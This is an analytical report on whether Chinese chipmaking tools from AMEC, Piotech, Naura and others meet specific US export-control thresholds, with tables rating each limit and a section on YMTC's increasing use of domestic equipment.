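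Two other AMEC products carry the label "high selectivity". The Primo HD-RIEe is a directional etcher for insulating materials, and the other product is a cleaning chamber that prepares a wafer for the growth of a crystal layer, which normally means stripping a thin oxide from silicon. Neither has to remove silicon-germanium while leaving silicon in place, so even a very high selectivity ratio for either would not show that AMEC passes c.1.a.

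A Chinese memory maker might test such an etcher in production before any Chinese logic factory does. Some designs for 3D DRAM start from alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, as gate-all-around transistors do. AMEC lists 3D DRAM among the intended uses of its research on selective etching.

The missing ratio is weak evidence that AMEC's machine is behind. The American company Applied Materials promises "unprecedented selectivity" without giving a number in *Producer® Selectra® Etch*, its product page for an established selective etcher. Toolmakers usually share such figures with customers under confidentiality agreements, because the result depends on the customer's materials and recipe.

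Wet etching has a matching limit in 3B001.c.2. AMEC has specialised in dry processes, and it said in its annual report that its planned purchase of a Hangzhou equipment company was meant to fill its gap in wet equipment.

### Vertical connections for stacked memory

AMEC's Primo TSV 300E etches through-silicon vias in 300 mm wafers. AMEC reports repeat orders from factories that package chips side by side on a silicon base or stacked on top of one another. In 2025 the machine passed tests for etching vias in 3D chips, and a leading Chinese customer approved it for a process that bonds whole wafers together. AMEC does not mention high-bandwidth memory as a use, though making that memory involves a similar step.

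AMEC's annual report gives no aspect ratio, etch rate or depth variation for the TSV 300E, the three figures that determine whether a machine passes 3B001.c.4. The required 10:1 aspect ratio is probably the easiest to reach, since the same customer approved the machine for deep-trench capacitors, which store charge on the walls of holes much deeper than they are wide.

Repeat orders show that the TSV 300E is useful, but its speed is harder to infer, because a packaging factory could accept a slower machine if the price was low enough. Etching also slows as a via gets deeper, so a machine that exceeds the required 7 µm per minute in a wide, shallow trench may not do so in a via 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep.

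AMEC has built an alpha version of a successor, the Primo Twin-Star DSE, with tighter control of metal contamination and stray particles. That would suit vias in finished memory chips, where a little misplaced metal can ruin a cell. The annual report does not describe a machine for the later step that exposes the buried ends of the vias, which 3B001.c.3 covers.

### The answers, limit by limit

In the table, "no public evidence" means that AMEC's reports and launch material do not include enough information to judge at least one deciding condition, so the machine may still meet the threshold. The first row lists the headline aspect ratio separately from the legal paragraphs that contain it.

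| Limit | AMEC's machine and its stage | Undisclosed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio above 30:1 in insulating material, taken alone | Deep-hole etcher, 60:1, in volume use | Nothing needed for this condition | Passes |
| 3B993.c.2: above 30:1 in openings under 40 nm | Deep-hole etcher, in volume use | Narrowest opening | Probably passes |
| 3B993.c.1: above 30:1 in openings under 100 nm, with pulsed power and a valve under 300 milliseconds | Deep-hole etcher, in volume use | Opening width, valve speed | No public evidence |
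| 3B993.c.3: pulsed power, a valve under 500 milliseconds and at least 10 heating zones | Logic etchers in volume use; a newer prototype with fast-switching gas | Valve speed, heating zones | No public evidence |
| 3B001.c.1.c: pulsed power, a valve under 300 milliseconds and at least 20 heating zones | As above | Valve speed, heating zones | No public evidence |
| 3B001.c.1.a: dry silicon-germanium selectivity of 100:1 | Chemical vapour etcher, in development | Materials, selectivity | No public evidence |
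| 3B001.c.2: wet silicon-germanium selectivity of 100:1 | None reported | Everything | No public evidence |
| 3B001.c.3: exposing the ends of vias | None reported | Everything | No public evidence |
| 3B001.c.4: through-silicon vias | Primo TSV 300E, with repeat orders | Aspect ratio, speed, depth variation | No public evidence |

None of AMEC's published figures is below a limit, so no machine is rated "falls short". The two positive answers both concern the deep-hole limit, which BIS moved to its looser tier in December 2024. AMEC's published material is not enough to tell whether its machines pass any of the limits that still apply to every buyer in China.

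AMEC held 2,047 patents at the end of 2025, but patents would be a poor way to fill these gaps because a toolmaker can patent a valve or a chuck that it never puts into a product.

Naura's first-half revenue was 20.06 billion yuan, three times AMEC's, according to Zhitong Finance's *North China Chuang (002371.SZ) announced semi-annual results* (2026), which uses a literal translation of Naura's Chinese name. Naura built its etching business mainly on machines for silicon and metal, so the limits on heating zones, selective etching and through-silicon vias are more relevant to it than those on deep holes in insulators. Factories are buying Naura's equipment, but its revenue includes sales of furnaces, deposition tools and cleaning tools, and can't be used to judge the hardware in its etchers.

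Newer firms are also entering the market. SiCarrier, a toolmaker with links to Huawei, showed an etcher among five types of new equipment at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ firm makes impressive debut at semiconductor fair* (2025). The display is much better evidence that SiCarrier wants to sell the etcher than that the etcher works in a factory.

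### How far ahead the best foreign etchers are

In June 2012, the American company Applied Materials launched an etcher for 3D NAND that it said could cut features at an aspect ratio of 80:1, and it had already shipped more than 30 chambers (Applied Materials, 2012). Taken at face value, these figures would put AMEC's production machine, at 60:1, behind the state of the art in 2012.

That conclusion would be unfair to AMEC, because aspect ratio is only part of the difficulty. Toolmakers choose which test structure to report, and a hole can reach 80:1 and still bow in the middle, twist or narrow to a point. A NAND factory needs to etch billions of nearly identical holes on every wafer, fast enough to be economical. For the same reason, AMEC's 90:1 figure does not show that it has overtaken any competitor.

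Lam and Tokyo Electron have published more informative figures for their low-temperature processes. When Lam launched its third-generation process, Cryo 3.0, in 2024, it claimed it could etch holes up to 10 µm deep whose width varied by less than 0.1% from top to bottom. Almost 1,000 of Lam's low-temperature chambers were already making 3D NAND. In 2023 Tokyo Electron described a process for making NAND with more than 400 layers. The process etched 10 µm deep in 33 minutes, or about 0.3 µm per minute.

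If the XD-RIE's holes are 100 nm wide, its 9 µm depth is close to those depths. But AMEC launched the tool two years after Lam's third generation, and the launch coverage includes no figures for speed or for how much the hole width varies. AMEC is probably several years behind in production experience with low-temperature etching of deep holes, though it can shorten that gap if Chinese memory makers give it enough wafers to learn on.

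AMEC itself claims to be closer. In its first-half notice, it said that customers had verified several new machines, that their key specifications were at an advanced international level, and that some were better than those of standard foreign tools. It did not name the machines or the specifications, and a foreign company's standard configuration may be well short of its best. AMEC also said that it now develops a new tool in two years or less, down from three to five. If that is true, it can bring out a new generation of etchers about as often as BIS has been revising the limits.

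Leading toolmakers are also advancing. Applied Materials' *Precision from the Bottom Up* presents the company's Sym3 Z Magnum etcher, which controls ions with pulsed voltage, a technique Applied introduced in 2025 to overcome the constraints of radio-frequency control. BIS's hardware limits refer to pulsed radio-frequency power. A machine can have both, but if etchers come to depend on pulsed voltage alone, those limits could miss some of the best ones.

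### The Samsung and SK Hynix tests

The best evidence of AMEC's standing would be a trial by a chipmaker that already runs American etchers on the same steps. Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (5 August 2026) reports that two such chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, were evaluating AMEC equipment for their factories in China, according to three people familiar with the matter. Two of the three said the companies began testing etchers about two years earlier.

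Samsung told Reuters that it had not tested AMEC equipment for its China factory or considered doing so. SK Hynix declined to comment, and AMEC did not immediately respond. The accounts of both chipmakers come from the same unnamed sources, but the SK Hynix account is somewhat stronger because the company did not deny it.

The sources said that Samsung and SK Hynix feared future American rules might stop suppliers from repairing the tools already in their Chinese plants. Both companies therefore wanted Chinese machines in reserve to maintain and upgrade their existing lines, not to expand them. This motive is plausible. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi, mostly with American etchers. In 2025 Washington withdrew the standing permission under which these plants imported American tools, and later replaced it with a licence for 2026.

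If the account is right, engineers with long experience of Lam and Applied machines thought an AMEC etcher was good enough to try. According to Reuters' sources, the use of AMEC tools at leading Chinese chipmakers helped persuade them. But Reuters did not report the model, the process step or the results. A memory factory has many etching steps that are much easier than etching its deepest holes, and a chipmaker would sensibly start a new supplier on one of those.

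Success on a difficult step would also not show whether the machine passes the export-control limits, because a factory would judge it by its yield, running costs and breakdowns, while the limits concern its valves and heating zones.

After about two years, the trials had not led to a decision on wider use. The machines may have disappointed, but qualification is also slow, and both companies could still get American tools, so they would have had little reason to take a risk on a production line before they needed to. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights told Reuters that Chinese tools can cost 20% to 30% less than comparable foreign ones, but the lower price may not have been enough to justify that risk.

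South Korean chipmakers have tried AMEC's etchers before. In the early years of 3D NAND, the company announced that a leading South Korean manufacturer had put AMEC's Primo SSC AD-RIE on a pilot line for "3D V-NAND", Samsung's name for the technology. Silicon Semiconductor reported that a large Korean memory company also placed repeat orders. These orders did not grow into a large business in South Korea. AMEC's total sales outside mainland China and Taiwan were only 111 million yuan in 2025.

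Washington's next move could also push the Korean companies away from Chinese suppliers. A month before the Reuters story, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) reported that both were replacing some Chinese-made tools with South Korean, American and other ones. The two accounts are compatible if the companies want Chinese machines only as a fallback for their plants in China. Reuters found it unclear whether they would ever install such machines in South Korea, where they would worry about security and design theft.

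## Chinese deposition, cleaning and inspection tools measured against the limits

Deposition tools are harder to compare with the American limits than etchers are. AMEC probably makes machines that pass three of the country-wide limits in 3B001. One covers atomic layer deposition of tungsten, another covers atomic layer deposition of the metal in a transistor's gate, and the third covers the growth of silicon-germanium crystal layers. All three depend more on what a machine is for than on how well it works. Most of the other deposition limits depend on a film property or a recipe that Chinese makers don't publish.

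### Why the match is harder

AMEC advertises the high aspect ratio its etcher can achieve because it helps sell the tool. The deposition limits concern details that are less useful for marketing, such as the number of fluorine atoms in a tungsten film or the order in which a machine carries out three steps.

Piotech (拓荆科技), a company in Shenyang, specialises in insulating films. *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of its annual report, lists many of its films by codes such as LoK-II and ACHM. Its report for the first half of 2025 describes LoK-II as having a lower dielectric constant than LoK-I, and ACHM as an amorphous carbon hard mask that resists etching well. The strictest limits on such films are a dielectric constant below 3.0 and a carbon density above 1.7 g/cm³, but Piotech's descriptions don't give either figure for its films.

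Even a published density would apply to only one recipe. Depositing amorphous carbon at a higher temperature generally drives out more of its hydrogen and leaves a denser film, so the same chamber might make films on either side of the density limit.

Some limits depend on how gases are piped into a machine. Paragraph d.2 of 3B993, as printed in the Federal Register (2024), covers furnaces that coat a vertical stack of wafers with a silicon-carbon insulator. It applies only if the furnace has at least two vertical injectors and feeds the silicon source and propene, a gas that supplies carbon, through a different injector from the nitrogen or oxygen source. Naura sells vertical furnaces, but an outsider would need the gas diagram to tell whether one meets these criteria. A maker that routed the gases differently could deposit much the same film without the furnace being covered by d.2.

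### Tungsten and other metals

AMEC (中微公司) has a small but fast-growing film deposition business. Its 2025 annual report put sales of low-pressure chemical vapour deposition tools at about 506 million yuan, more than three times the 2024 figure and 4% of the company's revenue. AMEC had shipped more than 300 reaction stations for depositing films, and customers had placed repeat orders for both its chemical vapour and atomic layer deposition tools.

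The tungsten tools are the most relevant to the limits. According to a company update reposted on a defence forum, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, AMEC sells one machine for ordinary chemical vapour deposition of tungsten, one for deep, narrow holes and one for atomic layer deposition. Together they cover every use of tungsten in memory chips and have passed tests at important memory customers. A forum is a poor source, but the update is consistent with AMEC's own report of repeat orders.

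If the claim is right, the atomic layer machine probably passes 3B001.d.7, which covers tools that deposit tungsten below 500 °C in channels less than 40 nm wide. To make 3D NAND, a factory stacks alternating layers of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, etches out the nitride and fills the gaps with metal. The metal forms the word lines, the wires that select a layer of cells. If each pair of layers is 50 nm thick, a gap is roughly 25 nm high, and a lining makes it narrower. Factories normally deposit tungsten well below 500 °C. The main doubt is whether AMEC's customers use the atomic layer machine for these gaps or fill them by chemical vapour deposition.

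AMEC's deep-hole tungsten machine does a harder job that no limit describes. AMEC said in its annual report that contacts in tall NAND stacks reach aspect ratios of 40:1 to 60:1 or more, and that both the lining and the tungsten have to reach the bottom. The limits on chemical vapour deposition of tungsten concern selective growth and fluorine content, not aspect ratio. AMEC describes the usual process as a titanium nitride lining followed by tungsten, unlike the barrier-free growth in 3B001.d.12. It mentions barrier-free processes as an industry development, not as something its own machine does.

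In September 2025, AMEC launched three atomic layer deposition machines for the metal in a transistor's gate, one each for titanium nitride, titanium-aluminium and tantalum nitride. The titanium-aluminium machine probably passes the threshold in 3B001.d.8, which covers equipment for titanium-aluminium carbide. Its film is probably this carbide, because the aluminium usually comes from an organic compound that leaves carbon in the film, and engineers often shorten the carbide's name to "TiAl". The machine needs a source for each metal, which meets one of the control's conditions, and the conditions on the source vessel and the work function exclude few machines of this kind. The launch alone does not show that any factory uses the machine to make chips.

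Piotech's atomic layer machines deposit aluminium oxide, aluminium nitride, titanium nitride and titanium oxynitride. These compounds include both metals in d.8, but Piotech does not list the carbide. 杨, 陈 and colleagues (2026), analysts at Ping An Securities, reported that Piotech's first atomic layer machine for titanium nitride had passed a customer's validation. AMEC considers such films the main choice for lining narrow contacts. However, a machine that only deposits titanium nitride passes no deposition limit, because BIS mentions titanium nitride deposition only as one step in a longer sequence.

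Chinese tools for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium are further off. AMEC said that more than twenty other machines for conducting films would reach the market in stages and cover every class of advanced metal, but it gave no date for a molybdenum or ruthenium tool. The first Chinese ruthenium tool could meet the threshold in 3B001.d.13. That paragraph covers any equipment designed to deposit ruthenium from an organometallic compound with the wafer between 20 °C and 500 °C, a range that includes almost any practical process.

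The plating limit, 3B001.d.1, covers only tools designed for cobalt. Most plating in chip factories deposits copper, so a maker can ship many plating tools without passing the limit. ACM Research (2026), whose Shanghai subsidiary makes most of its tools, announced in its second-quarter results that it had shipped its 2,000th electroplating chamber. Factories making logic, memory and stacked chips are adopting the machines. ACM would pass the limit only if at least one of its chambers were designed for cobalt.

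Naura is strongest in physical vapour deposition, which the limits cover only narrowly. Paragraph d.20 of 3B001 covers machines that use electromagnets to guide ions and are specially designed to deposit tungsten in features at least three times as deep as they are wide. Paragraph d.4.d covers systems that line copper wiring with cobalt or ruthenium from an organometallic vapour and then sputter copper on top. A Naura machine that only sputters copper falls outside d.4.d, regardless of the film's quality. Naura also makes chemical vapour and atomic layer chambers, so it has the skills to combine the two steps in d.4.d.

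### Insulators and hard masks

Piotech is much larger than AMEC in deposition. According to 杨 and colleagues, it earned about 5.14 billion yuan from plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition in 2025, up 75%, and about 301 million yuan from atomic layer deposition, up 192%. Its carbon hard mask machine was among the products that had passed customer tests in quantity and entered volume production for advanced memory and logic.

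That is some evidence of quality, but it doesn't show whether the tool exceeds the legal limits. The density limits are 1.6 g/cm³ in 3B993 and 1.7 g/cm³ in 3B001, and carbon masks in chip factories range from well below both to above both. A customer making tall NAND stacks would want a thick, dense mask, so Piotech has a commercial reason to exceed both limits. Its public description doesn't show whether it exceeds either.

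The low-k films, which reduce interference between wires, probably meet the limits on dielectric constant. Piotech's LoK-I is silicon oxide with added carbon, a type of film that typically has a constant of about 3, and LoK-II has a lower one. But 3B001.d.15 also requires the machine to fill gaps narrower than 25 nm between existing metal lines without leaving voids. Piotech describes LoK-I as an insulating layer between levels of wiring. Factories deposit that layer flat in ordinary copper wiring, so a machine can succeed there without filling a narrow gap.

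Paragraph d.17 covers equipment that deposits a low-k film with a dielectric constant below 3.0 and cures (hardens) it with ultraviolet light on a single platform, over metal lines less than 24 nm apart from centre to centre. Piotech sells an ultraviolet curing machine for LoK-II and says customers can use it as a set with a deposition tool. Two separate machines would not meet the single-platform condition. A spacing below 24 nm is also tighter than any that Chinese factories are known to produce in volume, so Piotech would have trouble finding a domestic customer to test such a tool.

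Piotech gives aspect ratios for three types of machine that fill trenches with insulator. The first works below 5:1, the second below 7:1, and the third, which deposits a film that flows like a liquid before it sets, above 7:1. The third type exceeds the 5:1 ratio in BIS's limits on silicon-carbon insulators, but the film Piotech names for it is silicon dioxide, which contains no carbon.

A closer candidate is Piotech's plasma-enhanced atomic layer deposition machine for SiCO, a film of silicon, carbon and oxygen. 杨 and colleagues list it among the tools whose production use grew quickly in 2025. To pass 3B001.d.14, the machine must generate its radicals away from the wafer and coat openings under 35 nm wide, or under 70 nm for the looser limit in 3B993. Piotech recommends atomic layer deposition in general for very narrow, deep trenches, but does not state where this machine generates its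 plasma or how narrow an opening it can coat.

The published films are clearly below the limit for DRAM capacitors. BIS requires a dielectric constant above 35 even in the looser tier, and aluminium oxide, which has the highest constant of the thermal atomic layer films Piotech lists, is at about 9. The list is not exhaustive, so the machine might be able to deposit other films that exceed the limit.

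Neither 3B001 nor 3B993 has a paragraph covering some of Piotech's most useful products, so they have no limit to pass. Its machines for depositing alternating oxide and nitride layers build the stack that becomes 3D NAND, and they went into volume production along with the carbon mask tools. Another machine coats the back of a wafer to flatten it after thick films have bent it. Piotech also lists a bonding machine that places chips on a wafer for high-bandwidth memory. A good domestic stacking tool helps a Chinese memory factory just as a good etcher does, but a comparison with the control thresholds would leave out that gain.

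### Silicon-germanium crystal layers

Epitaxy grows a film whose atoms line up with the crystal underneath, such as the silicon and silicon-germanium stack for gate-all-around transistors. If the wafer gets too hot, germanium spreads and blurs the boundaries between layers. Paragraph a.4 of 3B001 therefore covers silicon and silicon-germanium epitaxy machines that have a cleaning chamber and a growth chamber designed to work at 685 °C or below.

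AMEC said in its annual report that it had delivered a machine for silicon and silicon-germanium epitaxy to a customer for production testing, and that the customer thought highly of it. Factories commonly grow silicon-germanium at 500 °C to 700 °C, and a single recipe at 650 °C would be enough to meet the temperature limit. The machine passes the export-control threshold if AMEC fits its epitaxy cleaning chamber to it, as makers of such tools usually do.

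BIS does not specify in a.4 how sharp or uniform the layers must be. A tool that grows one silicon-germanium layer in the source and drain of an older transistor can therefore meet a.4 even if it cannot grow the eight or so thin layers of a gate-all-around stack.

### Cleaning, annealing, implantation and inspection

The country-wide limits on wet cleaning concern how a machine dries the wafer. One covers single-wafer tools that treat the surface so that liquid leaves it more easily, and another covers drying with supercritical carbon dioxide or by sublimation, in which a solid turns directly into gas. Customers are evaluating a different kind of cleaner from ACM Research, which strips residue with hot sulphuric acid and hydrogen peroxide. The acid process may be valuable to an advanced factory, but whether the machine passes the limits depends only on how it dries the wafer.

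Annealing heats a wafer to repair its crystal or activate implanted atoms. One limit in 3B993 covers machines designed to heat a wafer above 1,000 °C for less than 2 milliseconds, which activates the atoms before they can move far. Beijing E-Town Semiconductor sells a flash-lamp machine for millisecond annealing. A recipe that peaks just above 1,000 °C would stay above that temperature only briefly, so the machine probably passes this limit. But it is weak evidence of China's own progress, because E-Town acquired the technology when it bought Mattson, an American toolmaker, in 2016.

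The limits on ion implanters are the easiest to meet. Paragraph b.2.a of 3B994 covers the ordinary working range of a medium-current implanter, the general-purpose type. Naura entered the ion implanter market in March 2025 with the Sirius MC 313, which processes 300 mm wafers. If this is a medium-current implanter, as its name suggests, it would be hard to design it to avoid the paragraph's limits.

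Inspection is much more demanding. Light with a wavelength below 400 nm is easy to provide and is one of the four kinds of source that satisfy 3B993.q.1 in the Federal Register, but finding defects of 21 nm or smaller is difficult. When a particle is much smaller than the wavelength, the amount of light it scatters is proportional to the sixth power of its diameter, so a 21 nm particle scatters one sixty-fourth as much as a 42 nm one. The machine also has to distinguish that faint signal from light from the circuit pattern, so a maker's sensitivity figure for blank wafers does not show whether its tool meets this limit.

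An electron-beam machine could pass sooner. A beam with a resolution of 1.65 nm, which is enough for another of the four conditions, can easily show a 21 nm defect. Electron beams scan slowly, but BIS set no minimum speed. AMEC has formed a subsidiary to develop electron-beam tools and staffed it with specialists who have more than ten years' experience, but its annual report described the tools only as planned products. In August 2026, AMEC said it had developed 24 film, polishing and inspection machines, but did not say how many were for inspection or how small a defect they could find.

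### Shares of the Chinese market

周 and 李 (2026), analysts at the brokerage Soochow Securities, estimated that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 13% in 2017 to 20% in 2024, and expected 22% for 2025. They put the Chinese share below 25% in each of cleaning, inspection, lithography, and photoresist coating and developing. Since the average across all tools is about 22%, that figure doesn't distinguish cleaning, where Chinese firms sell in volume, from lithography, where they sell very little for advanced use.

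Piotech's figures allow a finer estimate for deposition. Piotech put China's market for deposition tools at about $9.3 billion in 2025, and said that plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition makes up about 33% of the world deposition market and atomic layer deposition about 11%. If China buys the same mix, its markets for these two types were worth about $3.1 billion and $1.0 billion. The table uses an exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Naura's share is based on the "more than 10 billion yuan" it reported for deposition tools in 2024, and on the assumption that China's market was the same size that year as in 2025.

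| Tool type | Estimated share of sales in China | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All chipmaking tools | Chinese firms: 20% in 2024, 22% expected for 2025 | 周 and 李 |
| Cleaning, inspection, lithography, resist coating and developing | Chinese firms: below 25% in each, early 2026 | 周 and 李 |
| All deposition | Naura alone: about 15% in 2024 | Revenue and market size |
| Plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition | Piotech alone: about 23% in 2025 | Revenue and market size |
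| Atomic layer deposition | Piotech alone: about 4% in 2025 | Revenue and market size |

These figures are rough. Chinese factories may buy a different mix of machines than factories elsewhere do, and Piotech records revenue only after a customer accepts a machine, so its share of new deliveries was probably higher.

Of the tools in this section, Chinese makers are furthest ahead in plasma-enhanced deposition and probably furthest behind in inspecting patterned wafers for the smallest defects. Atomic layer deposition lies between them, with machines in production but few sales. A company's market share is a poor guide to whether its tools pass the limits. Piotech's sales are highest in the type of tool for which its published data are least able to settle that question. AMEC probably passes three country-wide limits, but its sales of low-pressure tools suggest it had under 1% of the deposition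 market in 2025.

### The answers, limit by limit

The answers mean the same as they do for etchers. Each answer applies only to the machine in its row, and another Chinese company may make a better one.

| Limit | Machine and its stage | Deciding point | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001.d.7: atomic layer tungsten in channels under 40 nm | AMEC tungsten tool, tested by memory makers | Use in word lines | Probably passes |
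| 3B001.d.8: work-function metal | AMEC titanium-aluminium tool, launched in 2025 | Carbon in the film | Probably passes |
| 3B001.a.4: silicon-germanium epitaxy | AMEC epitaxy tool, in customer testing | Cleaning chamber on the same machine | Probably passes |
| 3B001.d.2, d.10 and d.12: selective or low-fluorine tungsten | AMEC tungsten tools, tested by memory makers | Selectivity, fluorine content | No public evidence |
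| 3B001.d.1: cobalt plating | ACM Research plating tools, in volume use | Whether any are designed for cobalt | No public evidence |
| 3B001.d.13 and d.18: molybdenum and ruthenium | AMEC metal-film tools still to reach the market | Everything | No public evidence |
| 3B001.d.15: low-k gap fill | Piotech LoK-I and LoK-II tools | Filling gaps under 25 nm | No public evidence |
| 3B001.d.5 and 3B993.d.3: carbon hard masks | Piotech carbon mask tool, in volume use | Density; thickness for d.5 | No public evidence |
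| 3B001.d.14 and 3B993.d.1: silicon-carbon insulators | Piotech SiCO tool, in volume use | Plasma source, width of opening | No public evidence |
| 3B993.d.4: DRAM insulators | Piotech aluminium oxide tool | Dielectric constant of about 9, against a limit of 35 | Falls short |
| 3B001.p.2 and p.4: wafer drying | ACM Research acid cleaner, in customer testing | Drying method | No public evidence |
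| 3B993.o.2: millisecond annealing | E-Town flash-lamp tool, using acquired technology | Time above 1,000 °C | Probably passes |
| 3B994.b.2.a: ion implantation | Naura Sirius MC 313, launched in 2025 | Beam current and energy | Probably passes |
| 3B993.q.1: defects of 21 nm or smaller | AMEC electron-beam tools, in development | Smallest defect found | No public evidence |

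## From specification to production: Chinese tools in Chinese factories

Chinese chipmakers use Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools in volume production, but most of their equipment still comes from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Evidence that Chinese tools can handle the hardest steps comes mainly from unnamed sources. YMTC's third memory plant, the first large test of such tools, was not due to start operating until late 2026.

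### What a factory needs from a tool

To qualify an etcher, a factory first runs test wafers through it, then sends some product wafers through the new machine and the rest through the old one, and compares how many chips from each group work. A wafer can take about three months to pass through the plant, so engineers may wait that long to learn whether a change of recipe helped.

An etcher that cuts an excellent test hole can still fail this trial if its results vary across the wafer. The outer 10 mm of a 300 mm wafer makes up about 13% of its area. If the holes there stop short of the layer below, the factory loses about one chip in eight, even though the machine reaches its advertised aspect ratio everywhere else.

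Results also have to match from one machine to the next. A large plant may have dozens of chambers doing the same etch, and it sends each wafer to whichever is free. If one chamber cuts holes 2 nm wider than another, engineers have to adjust each chamber separately or reserve some chambers for certain products. Reserving chambers leaves some idle while wafers queue for others.

Uptime is the share of time a machine is ready for production. Suppose an American chamber processes 10 wafers an hour with 90% uptime, and a Chinese chamber processes 9 an hour with 80% uptime. The American chamber completes 216 wafers a day and the Chinese one about 173, so a factory would need 25% more Chinese chambers for the same output. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights says Chinese tools can cost 20% to 30% less. At that discount, the factory would spend no more on machines, but it would need more floor space and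 maintenance.

Low yield is harder to make up for. In the earlier example of 1,000 steps that each ruined 0.01% of the chips, about 90% worked at the end. If the factory moves 100 of those steps to tools that ruin 0.05% of the chips at each step, yield falls to about 87%. If it moves 500 steps, yield falls to about 74%, and each working chip costs about 22% more to make.

One difficult step can ruin as many chips as a hundred easy ones. A single deep-hole etch that ruins 5% of the chips would reduce the original 90% yield to 86%. A factory can therefore buy most of its machines at home and still depend on a foreign supplier for a few steps.

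China's own toolmakers say they need more time on production lines. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs* reports that Richard Chang of SMIC and Gerald Yin of AMEC appeared together on state television in May 2026 to ask chipmakers for more trials. Days earlier, other industry figures had said that the next three to five years would determine whether Chinese tools could move from working prototypes to machines with the yield, speed and uptime that volume production requires. Yin has a commercial interest in more trials, but the other industry figures were admitting that many Chinese tools are still unproven in volume production.

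### YMTC since its Entity List designation

YMTC has had more reason than most Chinese chipmakers to try domestic tools. BIS added it to the Entity List in December 2022, and American engineers need permission to service machines in plants that make advanced chips.

YMTC seems to have begun looking for replacements quickly. In April 2023, Pan and Cao's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC making progress* cited anonymous sources who described a secret project to make advanced NAND with only Chinese equipment, including large orders placed with Naura. TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024), drawing on Bloomberg and TechInsights, reported that YMTC had moved some production steps to equipment from AMEC, Naura and Piotech but still relied on ASML and Lam Research for key tools.

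More recent reports give figures for each plant. *세계 3위 中 YMTC, 낸드 장비 국산화 최대 70% 추진…삼성·SK 추격* (임, 2026) cites industry and brokerage sources for the two older plants. The figures for the newer plants come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, and *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026) summarises the figures for the fourth plant.

| YMTC plant in Wuhan | Status | Chinese share of tools | Reported by |
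|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | About 200,000 wafers a month between them | About 20% | 임 |
| Third | Due to start in late 2026 and reach 50,000 wafers a month in 2027 | More than 50% | Reuters |
| Fourth | Construction due to start in 2027; no formal orders for tools yet | Target of 60% to 70% | Jornal 24 Horas, from Reuters |

If these figures are right, YMTC will still depend mostly on foreign machines in 2027. Plants where 20% of the tools are Chinese would produce 200,000 wafers a month, and a plant where the share is 50% would produce 50,000, so the average weighted by capacity is 26%. 임 explains that replacing tools in a working plant is expensive and puts yield at risk, while engineers can design a new plant around Chinese machines.

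Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* gave a much higher estimate of YMTC's overall domestic share, 45% in 2025, before the third plant had opened. The two estimates may count different things. If a plant has 50 Chinese machines at $2 million each and 50 foreign ones at $6 million each, the Chinese share is 50% by number but 25% by value. None of the reports on YMTC's plants specifies which measure it uses.

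The type of tool matters more than the percentage. According to Reuters, the Chinese equipment in the third plant includes critical tools for stacking the chip's layers. These could be machines that deposit the layers, which Piotech already sells in volume, or etchers that cut holes through them, which are harder to make.

YMTC may be able to avoid etching the deepest holes. Notebookcheck expects the company to go beyond 300 layers by joining three stacks (*YMTC builds homegrown NAND production line to sidestep U.S. sanctions*). A stack of 100 layers at 50 nm each is 5 µm high, so a hole 100 nm wide through it has an aspect ratio of 50:1. AMEC reports reaching 60:1 with an etcher already in production. Joining stacks adds processing to every wafer, and a misaligned stack can ruin a chip.

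### What YMTC's chips and accounts can prove

Firms such as TechInsights cut chips open and examine them under a microscope. This can show how many layers a NAND chip has and how straight its holes are, but not who made the etcher or how many other chips on the wafer failed.

Notebookcheck, citing TechInsights, reported that YMTC had reduced the number of layers in its chips because yields were poor with Chinese tools. This claim has been widely repeated, but counting the layers in a purchased chip doesn't show why YMTC changed the number. The explanation is plausible because fewer layers mean shallower holes to etch, but a shortage of foreign tools or spare parts could have led YMTC to the same decision.

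YMTC's accounts are public because it is preparing to sell shares in Shanghai. DIGITIMES's *YMTC's high-profile IPO masks three long-term hurdles* (2026) reported revenue of about 47.0 billion yuan and a net profit of 33.4 billion yuan for the first quarter of 2026. That profit exceeded YMTC's total net earnings from earlier years. In the second quarter, YMTC shipped 14% of the world's NAND, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix, according to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026).

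The chips behind these results came from YMTC's two older plants, where about 80% of the tools are foreign, so the results are not evidence of good yields from Chinese tools. Memory prices were also very high. If YMTC had sold a fifth fewer chips at the same price and with the same total costs, it would still have earned about 24 billion yuan in the quarter. With margins this high, a chipmaker can stay profitable while it learns to use imperfect tools.

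The accounts suggest that YMTC has kept its foreign tools running without normal American support. According to 임, the older plants were running at 98% of capacity in early 2026. To sustain that more than three years after it was added to the Entity List, YMTC must have found spare parts and maintenance somewhere.

### The reports of an all-Chinese production line

In July 2025, DIGITIMES's *YMTC to pilot fully China-made NAND line in 2025* cited supply-chain sources who said YMTC would soon begin trial runs on a line with only Chinese tools. Tom's Hardware noted that the purpose was to test the machines, not to make chips in volume. Given the similar account from 2023, YMTC probably has had such a programme, but neither report described chips from the line going on sale.

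DIGITIMES's *China's YMTC aims for fully local chip production, but can it deliver?* reported that, according to market sources, YMTC wanted every tool in its third plant to be Chinese. But by April 2026, as the tools were being installed, Reuters' sources put the Chinese share at "more than 50%". Either the earlier sources were wrong or YMTC lowered its target.

Lithography is the main reason to doubt that any YMTC line uses only Chinese tools. In 2026, YMTC still depended on imported lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50 percent domestic tooling threshold*. One Chinese scanner, which its maker rates for 28 nm chips, saw little use in production plants. SMIC began testing another in late 2025, but it was years from volume production. People who describe a line as fully domestic may be excluding lithography.

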